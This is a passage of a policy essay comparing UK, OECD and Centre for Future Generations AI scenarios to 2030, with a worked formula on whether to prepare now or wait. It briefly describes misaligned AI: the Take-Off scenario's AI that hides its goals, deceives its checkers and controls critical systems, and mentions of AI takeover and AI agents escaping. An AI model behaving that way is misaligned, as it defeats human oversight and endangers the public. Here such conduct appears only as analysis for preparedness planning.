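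The centre's team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long stand-off, so the team wrote both endings. Elicitation is a good way to catch mistakes that outsiders can see, but it misses whatever all the invited experts overlook. To stay independent of commercial interests, the centre invited nobody who worked directly in the AI industry, although at least one of its experts had previously worked at OpenAI. The British government took advice for its 2026 scenarios from people at Google DeepMind and IBM, which gave it inside knowledge but made the work somewhat less independent.

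In *backcasting*, a team describes an outcome, asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until it reaches the present. The Government Office for Science recommends starting from a future that the government wants, then separating the steps it controls from those it can only influence. Backcasting also works for unwelcome outcomes. Suppose that in 2030 one company supplies the AI that runs most hospitals' administration, and it doubles its price. This hurts the hospitals because by 2029 they could no longer switch. They had closed their old systems in 2028, and the contracts they signed in 2027 gave them no right to take their data elsewhere. A health ministry that works through this example learns to check the data clause in next year's contracts. The exercise does not reveal other routes to the same problem, or outcomes the ministry never thought to start from.

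The *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, applies the same trick to a plan. Before approving the plan, team members imagine that it has already failed badly. Each person writes down the reasons alone, then the team pools them and fixes what it can. People who would not criticise a colleague's plan will often explain an imaginary failure, so the method brings out doubts that staff already have. One of the "shocks" that the Government Office for Science suggests testing is close to a pre-mortem. Officials suppose that AI companies and governments have agreed on safety checks, and that the checks fail because nobody can test a very general system in all its uses.

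A pre-mortem requires an existing plan, so it doesn't help find futures that nobody has planned for. The reasons for failure it produces, like any scenario, are also a poor guide to what is likely.

### The first British scenarios

The Government Office for Science combined several of these methods in 2023, working quickly to have the results ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. More than 70 experts contributed to the resulting paper and a companion paper. The office used research and workshops to identify 27 uncertainties, then grouped them into five broad ones: what AI can do, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

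For each of the five factors, the office wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, such as tightly controlled access and open access. It acknowledged that two outcomes per factor were unrealistically few, and used two only to keep the number of combinations manageable. This gave 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. Finally, the office restored the detail lost by using only two outcomes per factor. It wrote a full narrative for each of the five scenarios and scored each from 1 to 5 on every factor.

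In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open-source models cause harm through accidents and misuse. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies automate jobs and there is a public backlash. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different groups run moderately capable systems, some built for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a system may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower and investors lose interest.

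The office left new British government policies out of all five scenarios, so that officials could add a policy and see what it changed. It also excluded any largely favourable future, because most of its experts thought that reaching one would take government action. Because all five scenarios are difficult futures, officials can use them to test whether a protective measure would work, but will find it harder to learn from them that a measure costs more than it saves.

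### What the first set missed

The Government Office for Science published a new set in June 2026. It kept the old uncertainties with some changes, separated job losses from the use of AI to make a sixth, and rewrote every scenario. The new set again assumes no response from the British government and gives no likelihoods. These are the scores in the scenario texts. (The document's charts and one of its annexes differ from them by a point in places.)

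| 2026 scenario | Capability | Openness of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first set of scenarios had blurred the connection between AI's abilities and jobs. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for use, although mass displacement requires many firms to adopt AI. That combination was close to incoherent, yet it had passed the check, the vote and the review. The office raised the score to 5 in the scenario's successor. Treating job losses as a separate factor also let the office describe two futures with equally capable AI and very different effects. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks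 and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new work, and much of the profit goes abroad.

No scenario in the first set scored above 3 for global cooperation. The new scenario, Augmented Growth, scores high because dangerous AI incidents push allied countries to agree on safety standards. The office had run a small public consultation on the first set, in which people found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. This is unsurprising, since every scenario they discussed was difficult.

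"Knife's Edge" also changed a great deal in its new version, "Take-Off". The original scored 4 out of 5 for safety, which is odd because nobody could fully evaluate the system. In "Take-Off", the leading AI has picked up hidden goals during training, deceives the people who check it and controls critical systems. The security score is 1. The office says the first set of scenarios also covered misaligned AI, but less clearly.

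At the other end, "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering. Even a capability score of 1 on the new scale means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so scores from the two sets are not directly comparable. The change needs more justification than the office gives, because it leaves anyone who expects progress to stop soon without a scenario to plan with, and AI has been through long slumps before.

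### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, focuses mainly on what AI will be able to do. It describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario rates AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each ability.

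They argue that AI progress could stall because larger models may bring smaller gains, training in reasoning may not carry over from mathematics and coding to other work, or developers may run short of data or computing power. They cite passenger aircraft as a precedent, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. But they also note that researchers will probably find at least some better methods by 2030, and that larger models should still bring some improvement.

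The stall scenario in the OECD's February 2026 paper assumes that in mid-2030 AI will be able to complete, half of the time, software tasks that take people about four hours. That number was soon out of date. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for the same month the paper came out. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and success at software tasks is weak evidence of other abilities. But a planner who uses this scenario should first raise its starting point.

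The Centre for Future Generations covers a similar range, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, but includes much more politics. This table roughly matches the three sets of scenarios by speed of progress.

| Progress by 2030 | OECD | Centre for Future Generations | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly stops | Progress Stalls | Plateau | None |
| Slows | Progress Slows | Big AI | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
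| Stays rapid | Progress Continues | Diplomacy; Arms Race | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Runs away | Progress Accelerates | Take-off | Take-Off |

The centre's "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" scenarios are much the same until 2027. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident then slows the training of new models. In "Arms Race", a state-backed training project leads to a leap in AI research, and one version ends with an invasion of Taiwan. Hobbs and colleagues would put both under "Progress Continues" in their OECD set as long as the technology was the same. The OECD set distinguishes AI abilities in more detail, with eight variants in which they develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", whereas none of the centre's nine factors concerns robots. The OECD set would therefore be more useful to a transport ministry, and the centre's to a foreign ministry.

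In all three sets, both a marked slowdown and a runaway acceleration are plausible by about 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on more than one set. Hobbs and Docherty also contributed to the centre's scenarios, and Hobbs advised on the British ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, advised on both.

All three sets of scenarios omit some plausible futures, including one in which AI is extremely capable but few organisations use it much because of law, cost, habit or distrust. In that future, AGI could exist for years before it changed many jobs. The Government Office for Science concedes that highly capable AI could see little use, but its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI is more widely used. The OECD paths mostly leave out adoption, and the Centre for Future Generations dropped rapid uptake from its main factors because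 it thought uptake depended on the others.

The scenarios also leave out powerful open models that cause little harm. In both British sets, every scenario that scores 5 for open access scores 1 or 2 for safety or security. The centre removed the harmless version on purpose. A ministry that used these scenarios to test a ban on open models would therefore miss the case where the ban prevents no harm.

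The three sets contain little about a Chinese lead in AI. The British set of 2026 mentions one only as a possibility after 2030, and the centre's factor on the two countries is the size of the American lead. None of their lists of factors includes the use of AI to seize power within a country.

### Do expert votes remove the strangest futures?

A vote seems likely to favour familiar ideas. If each expert picks five of 13 scenarios, one that a single specialist thinks vital and everyone else finds bizarre will get one vote, so the people most likely to notice an unusual danger may be outvoted.

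The British record supports only part of this worry. The Government Office for Science removed 19 combinations for implausibility or incoherence before anyone voted, and the vote removed another eight. The office also asked its experts for a diverse set, which is better than asking for the most likely futures. Some frightening futures survived. The vote kept a scenario with a system too general to evaluate, and in 2026 workshops and reviewers accepted one with an AI that conceals its goals and might threaten human existence.

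The futures missing from these sets are mostly less eventful ones, such as a future in which a capable AI goes unused. Scenario builders want to give officials difficult problems to solve, and a future in which little goes wrong seems to offer none. A few strange futures were also left out, though not through a vote. The Centre for Future Generations considered a future in which at least half of Americans believe that AI systems are conscious, but left this belief out of its nine factors because it seemed to affect mostly how likely an international agreement would be and what it would contain.

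A better test would be to check whether events have moved towards any of the eight combinations that lost the 2023 vote. Meanwhile, a planning team can protect minority views with little effort by letting each expert save one scenario from elimination if they can explain how every step would happen. The first British report partly addressed this problem by listing "wildcards", or more radical outcomes, for each uncertainty, though these are useful only if somebody tests plans against them.

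### Spending without likelihoods

None of the three organisations says how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues think the future is too uncertain to assign probabilities, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. A finance ministry may reply that it cannot spend money without probabilities. For example, a measure that costs £2 million and would prevent £50 million of damage, but only in Take-Off, is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 4 per cent chance of happening. An official who puts the chance at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent will disagree about buying it, and adding detail to the scenario will not settle the disagreement.

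The objection is right about measures that help in only one future, but it is weaker when a measure helps in all of them. Each British scenario also assumes that the British government does nothing new, which the Government Office for Science itself calls implausible. Each is therefore very unlikely as written, and a forecaster could sensibly estimate only how likely it would be if the government did nothing new.

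People also supply their own likelihoods when scenarios come without any. Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios for hospitals and social care. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed that AI would be highly capable and worked with three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This in effect gave the two slower futures a weight of zero for that exercise. The department did this because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI if it came. But plans tested only in those three futures could leave hospitals paying for systems that never work as well as promised.

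J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with probabilities in "A Better Crystal Ball", a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article. Planners imagine several futures and, for each, write a cluster of short-term questions whose clear answers together indicate which future is approaching. Skilled forecasters put probabilities on the questions and update them as news arrives. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested not putting a probability on a whole scenario, given what Tetlock had found about scenarios and experts' probabilities.

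The British scenarios illustrate this. In Transformation Economy, open models trail the best closed ones by around 18 months, while in Open Frontier the gap has narrowed considerably. The Government Office for Science puts the recent gap at about three months, so a planner could ask forecasters whether the gap will exceed nine months at the end of 2027. A rising probability would count against Open Frontier, but it would not single out Transformation Economy, because open models also fall further behind in Take-Off. To separate those two, the planner could ask whether the leading American AI companies will have merged into a partnership with their government, as they do in Take-Off, or remained private, as they do in Transformation Economy.

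Other questions sound important but would hardly help anyone choose between the scenarios. A forecast about code is one example, because AI writes all or nearly all code in four of the five scenarios and is far better than people at software engineering in the fifth.

The proposal has limits. Forecasters do best on questions about the next year or so, so someone still has to judge what an answer about 2027 implies for 2030. If a government acts on a scenario, it can make that scenario less likely, and the old questions may then be misleading. Forecasters also cannot ask about a future that nobody has imagined, although they may notice that a scenario is missing. For example, if AI passed every test of ability but surveys showed that few firms were using it, the answers would fit none of the five British scenarios, and the office would know that it needed to add another.

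## The case for preparing early, and the objections

A ministry that has chosen its scenarios must still decide whether to prepare for them now or later. The argument for starting now has five premises:

1. The scenario is plausible.
2. It would do great harm.
3. Preparation would reduce the harm.
4. Preparation takes longer than the warning will allow.
5. The cost is modest.

Each premise has critics, and an official who rejects any of them may be right to wait, or to do nothing.

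### Where each premise can fail

Suppose one AI provider handles appointments, prescriptions and staff rotas for most of a country's hospitals, and the health ministry wonders what would happen if the service stopped for three weeks. The scenario is easy to accept because computer services often fail. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a larger version in which the major AI providers fail together and disrupt banks, hospitals and food distribution worldwide.

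Other scenarios meet more resistance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some AI risks are "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question by taking more measurements. Nobody can settle the chance of a nuclear war by taking measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong goals causes a disaster, as speculative. They argue that organisations will try out a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and that a system which took orders too literally would fail. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem,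 and note that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect.

Their distinction is a good reason to pay for research, but it does not make misalignment implausible. The argument about minor jobs also looks weaker since the July attack on Hugging Face, although an attack on one company is much less serious than a catastrophe.

The harm from a cyberattack on hospitals is easier to estimate than the harm from human extinction. In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million, and a ministry could start from that figure. No such figure exists for human extinction. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent and conclude that the loss is almost unlimited. Narayanan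 and Kapoor object that calculations involving infinities tend to lead to absurd conclusions. A planner can avoid this problem by counting only losses that have an upper limit.

Preparation may also reduce one harm and increase another. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only a few developers to build powerful AI might help contain a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, but they warn that it would also concentrate the market. Making powerful models widely available would have the opposite effects. Before choosing either policy, a government should weigh the harm the policy would prevent in one future against the harm it would do in others. Keeping paper forms in hospitals has no such drawback, though the forms will help only if staff have practised using them.

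The case for urgency rests mostly on the premise that preparation takes a long time. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says its researchers commonly find that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives, but this short statement gives no evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue more specifically that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job all require years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waited for mass job losses before starting would leave people unprotected when they most needed help.

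In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare waiting for certainty about AI to buying home insurance once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door. The comparison is fair, but whether a warning comes in time depends on the preparation needed. Someone who only needs to pick up a fire extinguisher can still do so after seeing smoke.

Governments would have much more warning if AI changed society slowly. In a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that its transformative effects will take decades. But the warning would help only if governments acted on it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations, including parts of the NHS, did not install it in time. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations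 and reached other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, yet no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of what governments could do to prepare would cost little if it proved unnecessary. A draft plan is cheap, but a duplicate computer system for every hospital would be expensive. The ministry therefore has to compare the cost of each measure with the chance that it will be needed and the chance of a timely warning.

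### Preparing now or waiting for a warning

A short formula can express this comparison. Let *p* be the chance of the hospital failure, *b* the loss that preparation would avert and *c* the cost of preparing. Let *q* be the chance that the ministry gets a warning in time and acts on it, given that the failure is coming. Assume for now that there are no false alarms.

If the ministry prepares now, it pays *c* whatever happens and averts *b* if the failure comes. On average this is worth

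p·b − c

If the ministry waits, it pays and benefits only when the failure is coming and the warning is timely. The probability of that is p·q, so waiting is worth

p·q·(b − c)

Preparing now is better when the first quantity is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives

p·b·(1 − q) > c·(1 − p·q)

The left side is the average loss the ministry would suffer because no timely warning came. The right side is the average extra cost of paying in every case instead of only after a warning.

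Suppose the failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and preparation would cost £10 million and avert a loss of £200 million. Preparing now is worth £10 million on average, and waiting is worth £19 million multiplied by *q*, the chance of a timely warning. Waiting is worth more once *q* exceeds 10/19, or about 53 per cent. This table gives the threshold for other probabilities of failure and for a cheaper plan, with the averted loss still at £200 million.

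| Chance of the failure | Waiting wins above this chance of warning, if preparation costs £2 million | The same, if preparation costs £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | Waiting always wins |
| 5% | 81% | Waiting wins with any chance of a warning |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 20% | 96% | 79% |

A £2 million plan for a failure with a 2 per cent chance has almost the same threshold as a £10 million plan for one with a 10 per cent chance. Finding a plan that costs a fifth as much therefore strengthens the case for acting now about as much as showing that the failure is five times more likely, and it is often easier.

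False alarms strengthen the case for preparing now, because a ministry that waits for a warning will sometimes pay for a response it doesn't need. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm when no failure is coming, waiting costs an extra £1.8 million on average, and the chance of a timely warning needed to justify waiting rises from 53 to 62 per cent in the main example. This assumes that officials respond to every alarm. If they start ignoring half of all warnings because of false alarms, a 60 per cent chance of a timely warning becomes a 30 per cent chance of one they act on.

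Whether to prepare now or wait depends partly on how much of the loss each would avert. A ministry that prepares early may guess wrong about which services will fail. If its preparations would then avert only three-quarters of the loss, while later ones would avert all of it, waiting is better once the chance of a warning exceeds 26 per cent. But late preparations may be rushed. If they would avert only half the loss, preparing now is better even when a warning is certain.

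Some preparations are useful even if the scenario never happens. If the hospitals' backup arrangements would also save £4 million during ordinary power cuts, their net cost is £6 million and the threshold rises to 72 per cent.

The ministry can also pay for better warning. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of a timely warning but could raise this to 60 per cent by spending £1 million on monitoring. Waiting while monitoring would then be worth £10.4 million, slightly more than the £10 million from preparing at once. The ministry would still have to act early, but only to set up the monitoring.

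Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation. They argue that AI risk has no base rate and no precise model like those poker players use, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The formula can still show whether a disagreement affects the decision, though it does not make the estimates more reliable. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a timely warning, preparing now is worthwhile when the chance of the failure is above about 9.5 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 15 and 40 per cent can therefore agree to prepare. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of 9.5 per cent, they may need a decision rule that does not use probabilities.

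### Leaving problems to later AI

Some people argue that giving AI the right goals is the only problem that people need to work on now. They say a superintelligence with the right goals can solve the remaining problems itself, while one with the wrong goals will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They see little lasting benefit in paying people to search for more drug candidates by hand today if AI will soon speed up drug discovery. They also think preparation for nanotechnology can mostly wait, although a few people should learn about it. But they think an "intelligence explosion" is more likely than not this century, with AI doing so much research that a century of technological progress takes less than a decade. They give several reasons why preparation for some of the resulting problems cannot wait.

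The chance that later AI will make preparations cheaper is a weak reason to wait. If it cut the cost of the hospital preparations from £10 million to £1 million, the threshold would fall only from 53 to 50 per cent. The ministry would rarely benefit from the lower price, because it would pay for late preparations only if the failure were coming and a warning had arrived. The chance that later AI will make preparations much more effective would be a stronger reason to wait, provided the AI arrived before the failure.

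Some problems may arise before the AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group using moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control any superintelligence built there, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power.

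This reason is convincing because it depends on the order of events, so it holds whether AI progress is fast or slow. It assumes that moderately capable AI helps the plotters more than their opponents, but courts, journalists and loyal officials might have the same tools. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules that restrict them would help governments prepare and take few resources.

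Other problems may come late even though the chance to influence them ends early. Companies need machine-learning researchers today, so researchers could influence them by jointly refusing to work for any company that crossed certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. If AI does automate their work, this argument shows that the opportunity is temporary, but not that researchers will use it. They compete for jobs and disagree about the risks, so they may never act together.

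Governments can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They hope that rules made now will still apply when AI makes it possible to exploit the solar system's resources. The old agreement's survival is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because for most of that time nobody could make much money by breaking it. A lasting precedent may also be a bad one if the people who wrote it did not understand the technology.

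Time lags are a better reason to prepare early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, as did the European Union's AI Act, completed in 2024 (Wilkinson et al.). A superintelligence might not speed this up much, since people would still have to agree. Officials also need time to learn. Politicians and company heads usually stay in their posts for years, so the people in charge at the start of an intelligence explosion would probably still be there during its most important months. Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In the 2008 financial crisis they rescued banks very quickly, but through central banks and finance ministries that already existed. The lag is therefore a strong reason to build institutions early, but a weaker reason to decide in advance everything they will do.

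MacAskill and Moorhouse's last reason is based on the *veil of ignorance*, a philosophical idea in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. The United States and China do not know which of them will build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so both could agree to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to offer such a deal.

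But the winner would have no incentive to keep the deal either. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, and suggest that AI itself might help. Uncertainty about who will win also hasn't produced an agreement so far. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models, and the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty. Early agreement is more promising within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, and they already have courts and laws that could enforce such a rule. They would find it harder to agree once they knew which group was likely to benefit.

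### The costs of preparing too much

Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation could be chaotic. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have hired technical staff and learned to test and monitor AI systems earlier than necessary, but it could still use those staff and skills in the meantime.

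Critics of early preparation argue that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems or for useful applications of AI. Premature regulation can do more damage. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up, and restrictions on open models may concentrate power in a few firms. Badly written rules could also prevent people from using AI for defence, or discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so governments tend to give these losses too little weight compared with a vivid disaster.

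Supporters and critics of early preparation are mostly describing different measures. Supporters consider the cost of hiring and training people to test AI, while critics consider the cost of regulation, so both can be right. A government could hire the testers immediately and demand much stronger evidence before restricting what companies may release.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that, taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any spending on precautions. Someone can defend each extra safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. In the formula, if the possible loss *b* has no limit, then *p*·*b* exceeds any cost, however small *p* is, and the ministry never has a reason to stop spending.

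When the possible losses are limited, a planner can accept the case for some preparation without accepting every request for more, by judging each addition separately. Suppose the hospitals have already spent £10 million to avert a £200 million loss, and an official proposes spending another £10 million to avert a further £60 million. If the failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the second payment is worth only £6 million on average, so the ministry should refuse it even if it expects no warning of the failure.

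Treating a catastrophe as an unlimited loss creates another problem, because restrictions could also cause a catastrophe. For instance, they might deprive defenders of the AI they need to stop an attack. With an unlimited loss on both sides, the calculation would give no answer.

RAND favours government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, international forums and other measures that are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected technical route. Sarma and colleagues would match the timing of other policies to the evidence. In their view, security agencies should respond when an AI system first demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for a company to sell the system. Agencies should also plan for the shorter timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than building testing capacity too early. Most labour policies can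 wait for measurable effects on jobs or wages, provided the government has already built the programmes it would need.

Favouring measures that would be useful in every future is sensible, but every agency can describe its favourite project that way. Even a measure that would be useful in every future may not be worth its cost in some of them.

### General resilience instead of specific plans

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should act before harm occurs, but they would prepare more for shocks in general than for particular AI disasters. This approach, which they call *resilience*, involves making shocks, such as the sudden release of a powerful model, less likely to cause damage, and limiting the damage when they do.

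Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would strengthen institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. Others would improve governments' ability to respond, through more technical staff, research on AI risks and transparency rules for developers. They also propose early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for software makers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They think all of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They are more cautious about promoting competition and releasing open models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend both for now, as long as governments are ready to change course.

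They also want governments to avoid limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government needs more justification to require a licence for building AI than to fund defences against it, even if both policies cost the same and prevent the same harm. The formula leaves this out, because it treats a pound spent on forms the same as a pound lost to a ban.

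General resilience prepares a country for failures that no scenario writer has imagined, and people who disagree about superintelligence can support much of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose expectations for AI are very different, also favour measures that improve decisions across many problems. But resilience cannot replace specific plans, although it makes good ones more likely to work. Even with a free press and better technical staff, a hospital will need a list of patients when its computers stop. Someone has to decide beforehand who prints the list, how often, and who may order the change to paper.

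Critics have attacked the reasoning more than the recommendations. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, because AI is so unusual that it is especially important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up. Agreement on policy between people with such different views is some evidence that resilience is worth pursuing, though the essay also argues that the West should keep control of AI's direction, a much more specific aim.

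Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but thought its unpredictable new abilities justified restricting what companies could release. According to Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, its three objections are that extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

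These complaints are much weaker against contingency plans than against bans. A hospital that stores paper forms, for example, restricts nobody. The complaint about bypassing normal government is even a reason to plan early, because a parliament that debates emergency powers before a crisis can limit them and set an expiry date. If ministers have to improvise during the crisis, they may do so with little scrutiny.

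The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because resilience cannot be an alternative to extraordinary measures if nobody pays for it. It is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan's claim in his slides that there is work to do on preparedness for catastrophic risks but "we're on track". The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, with which both men are affiliated, quotes the essay's conclusion that getting policy right is hard but important for future technologies as well as for AI.

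LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, argues for "optionality", which means keeping governments able to respond well in a broad range of scenarios. This argument requires fewer assumptions than a case for one particular plan, but it still assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are profoundly uncertain, and that some government oversight of so powerful a technology is inevitable. If oversight is inevitable, refusing to prepare will only make the government's eventual response less well considered. Someone who thinks transformative AI is at least 30 years away would reject the argument's first assumption.

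### Plans waiting for a crisis

A good plan may be worth writing even when it has no chance of being adopted yet. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. Occasionally they come together and open a *policy window*, a short period in which a major change is possible. Specialists often have a solution ready long before then and wait for a problem to attach it to. When the window opens, officials have little time to invent anything new, so proposals already in circulation have a great advantage.

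Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to international rules for AI. They think rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of AI companies make binding agreements almost impossible now. A serious AI crisis could change this by making it too damaging to do nothing. This opportunity would pass as attention moved elsewhere and opponents regrouped. They think crises speed up the use of existing laws, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create them from nothing.

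Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Governments would settle the purpose, main obligations and wording in advance, and divide the text into parts so that they could use only those that suited the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the agreement. As a precedent, they cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before countries adopted the amendment, and having it saved time. But no sudden emergency prompted the amendment, so it is better evidence for the value of a ready draft than for what happens in a crisis.

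Their three main case studies give the theory mixed support. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments expanded the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new rules for banks. The WannaCry cyberattack led Britain to centralise its response to such attacks, but it produced few international rules because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 was far deadlier than either, yet Wilkinson and colleagues find that it left little lasting international machinery for similar threats. The World Health Organization used its emergency procedures but could not make governments follow its advice.

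Existing plans were not enough during the pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and people trust the experts and institutions that deal with it. An AI crisis might meet none of these conditions. If an AI system built in one country damaged another, the two governments could easily disagree about whether it was an accident. Three chosen cases also cannot show how often prepared plans succeed, because they leave out the many drafts that nobody used.

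The theory is still useful to the ministry because it separates writing a plan from adopting it. Writing a plan is slow but costs little, so under the formula it is usually worth doing now. Adopting the plan may require money, new laws or a quarrel with industry, and sometimes that can wait. If the health ministry cannot persuade parliament to make every hospital keep a backup system, it can still write the bill, estimate its cost and ask a few hospitals to try the system.

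A crisis also gives an advantage to bad plans that are ready. Companies and security agencies have their own drafts, and a frightened parliament may pass one that has little to do with what went wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that countries left out of the negotiations after the financial crisis had to live with rules that others wrote. A ministry that decides to wait should therefore find out who else is drafting and what they plan to propose.

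## Choosing preparations when probabilities are disputed

A ministry with several draft plans can rarely afford to carry out all of them. The comparison between acting now and waiting required a probability for the failure, and officials may disagree about that probability by a factor of ten or more. They can still often choose well if they compare how each preparation would perform in several futures before arguing about which future is likely.

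### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Many governments keep a *risk register*, a list that scores each danger by its likelihood and its impact. Officials prepare most for the dangers with the highest combined scores. This works well for river floods, because engineers have decades of records, but badly when people dispute the likelihood. Suppose an escape by AI agents would cost a country £20 billion, and floods cost it £50 million in an average year. An official who puts the yearly chance of the escape at 1 per cent expects an average loss of £200 million a year and ranks it above floods, while a colleague who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent expects £2 million and ranks it below them.

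Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this approach "predict-then-act" and argue that AI is too unpredictable for it. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The ranking was good in this case, since a pandemic did come. A more accurate probability would not have corrected the mistake of preparing for only one version of it. Britain's national assessment also has likelihood cut-offs that exclude some novel risks altogether.

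The alternative is to start with a government's options and test each against many futures. The drawback for a finance ministry is that these tests usually show that one option is better in some futures and another in the rest, whereas a register produces a single order of priority.

### How robust decision making works

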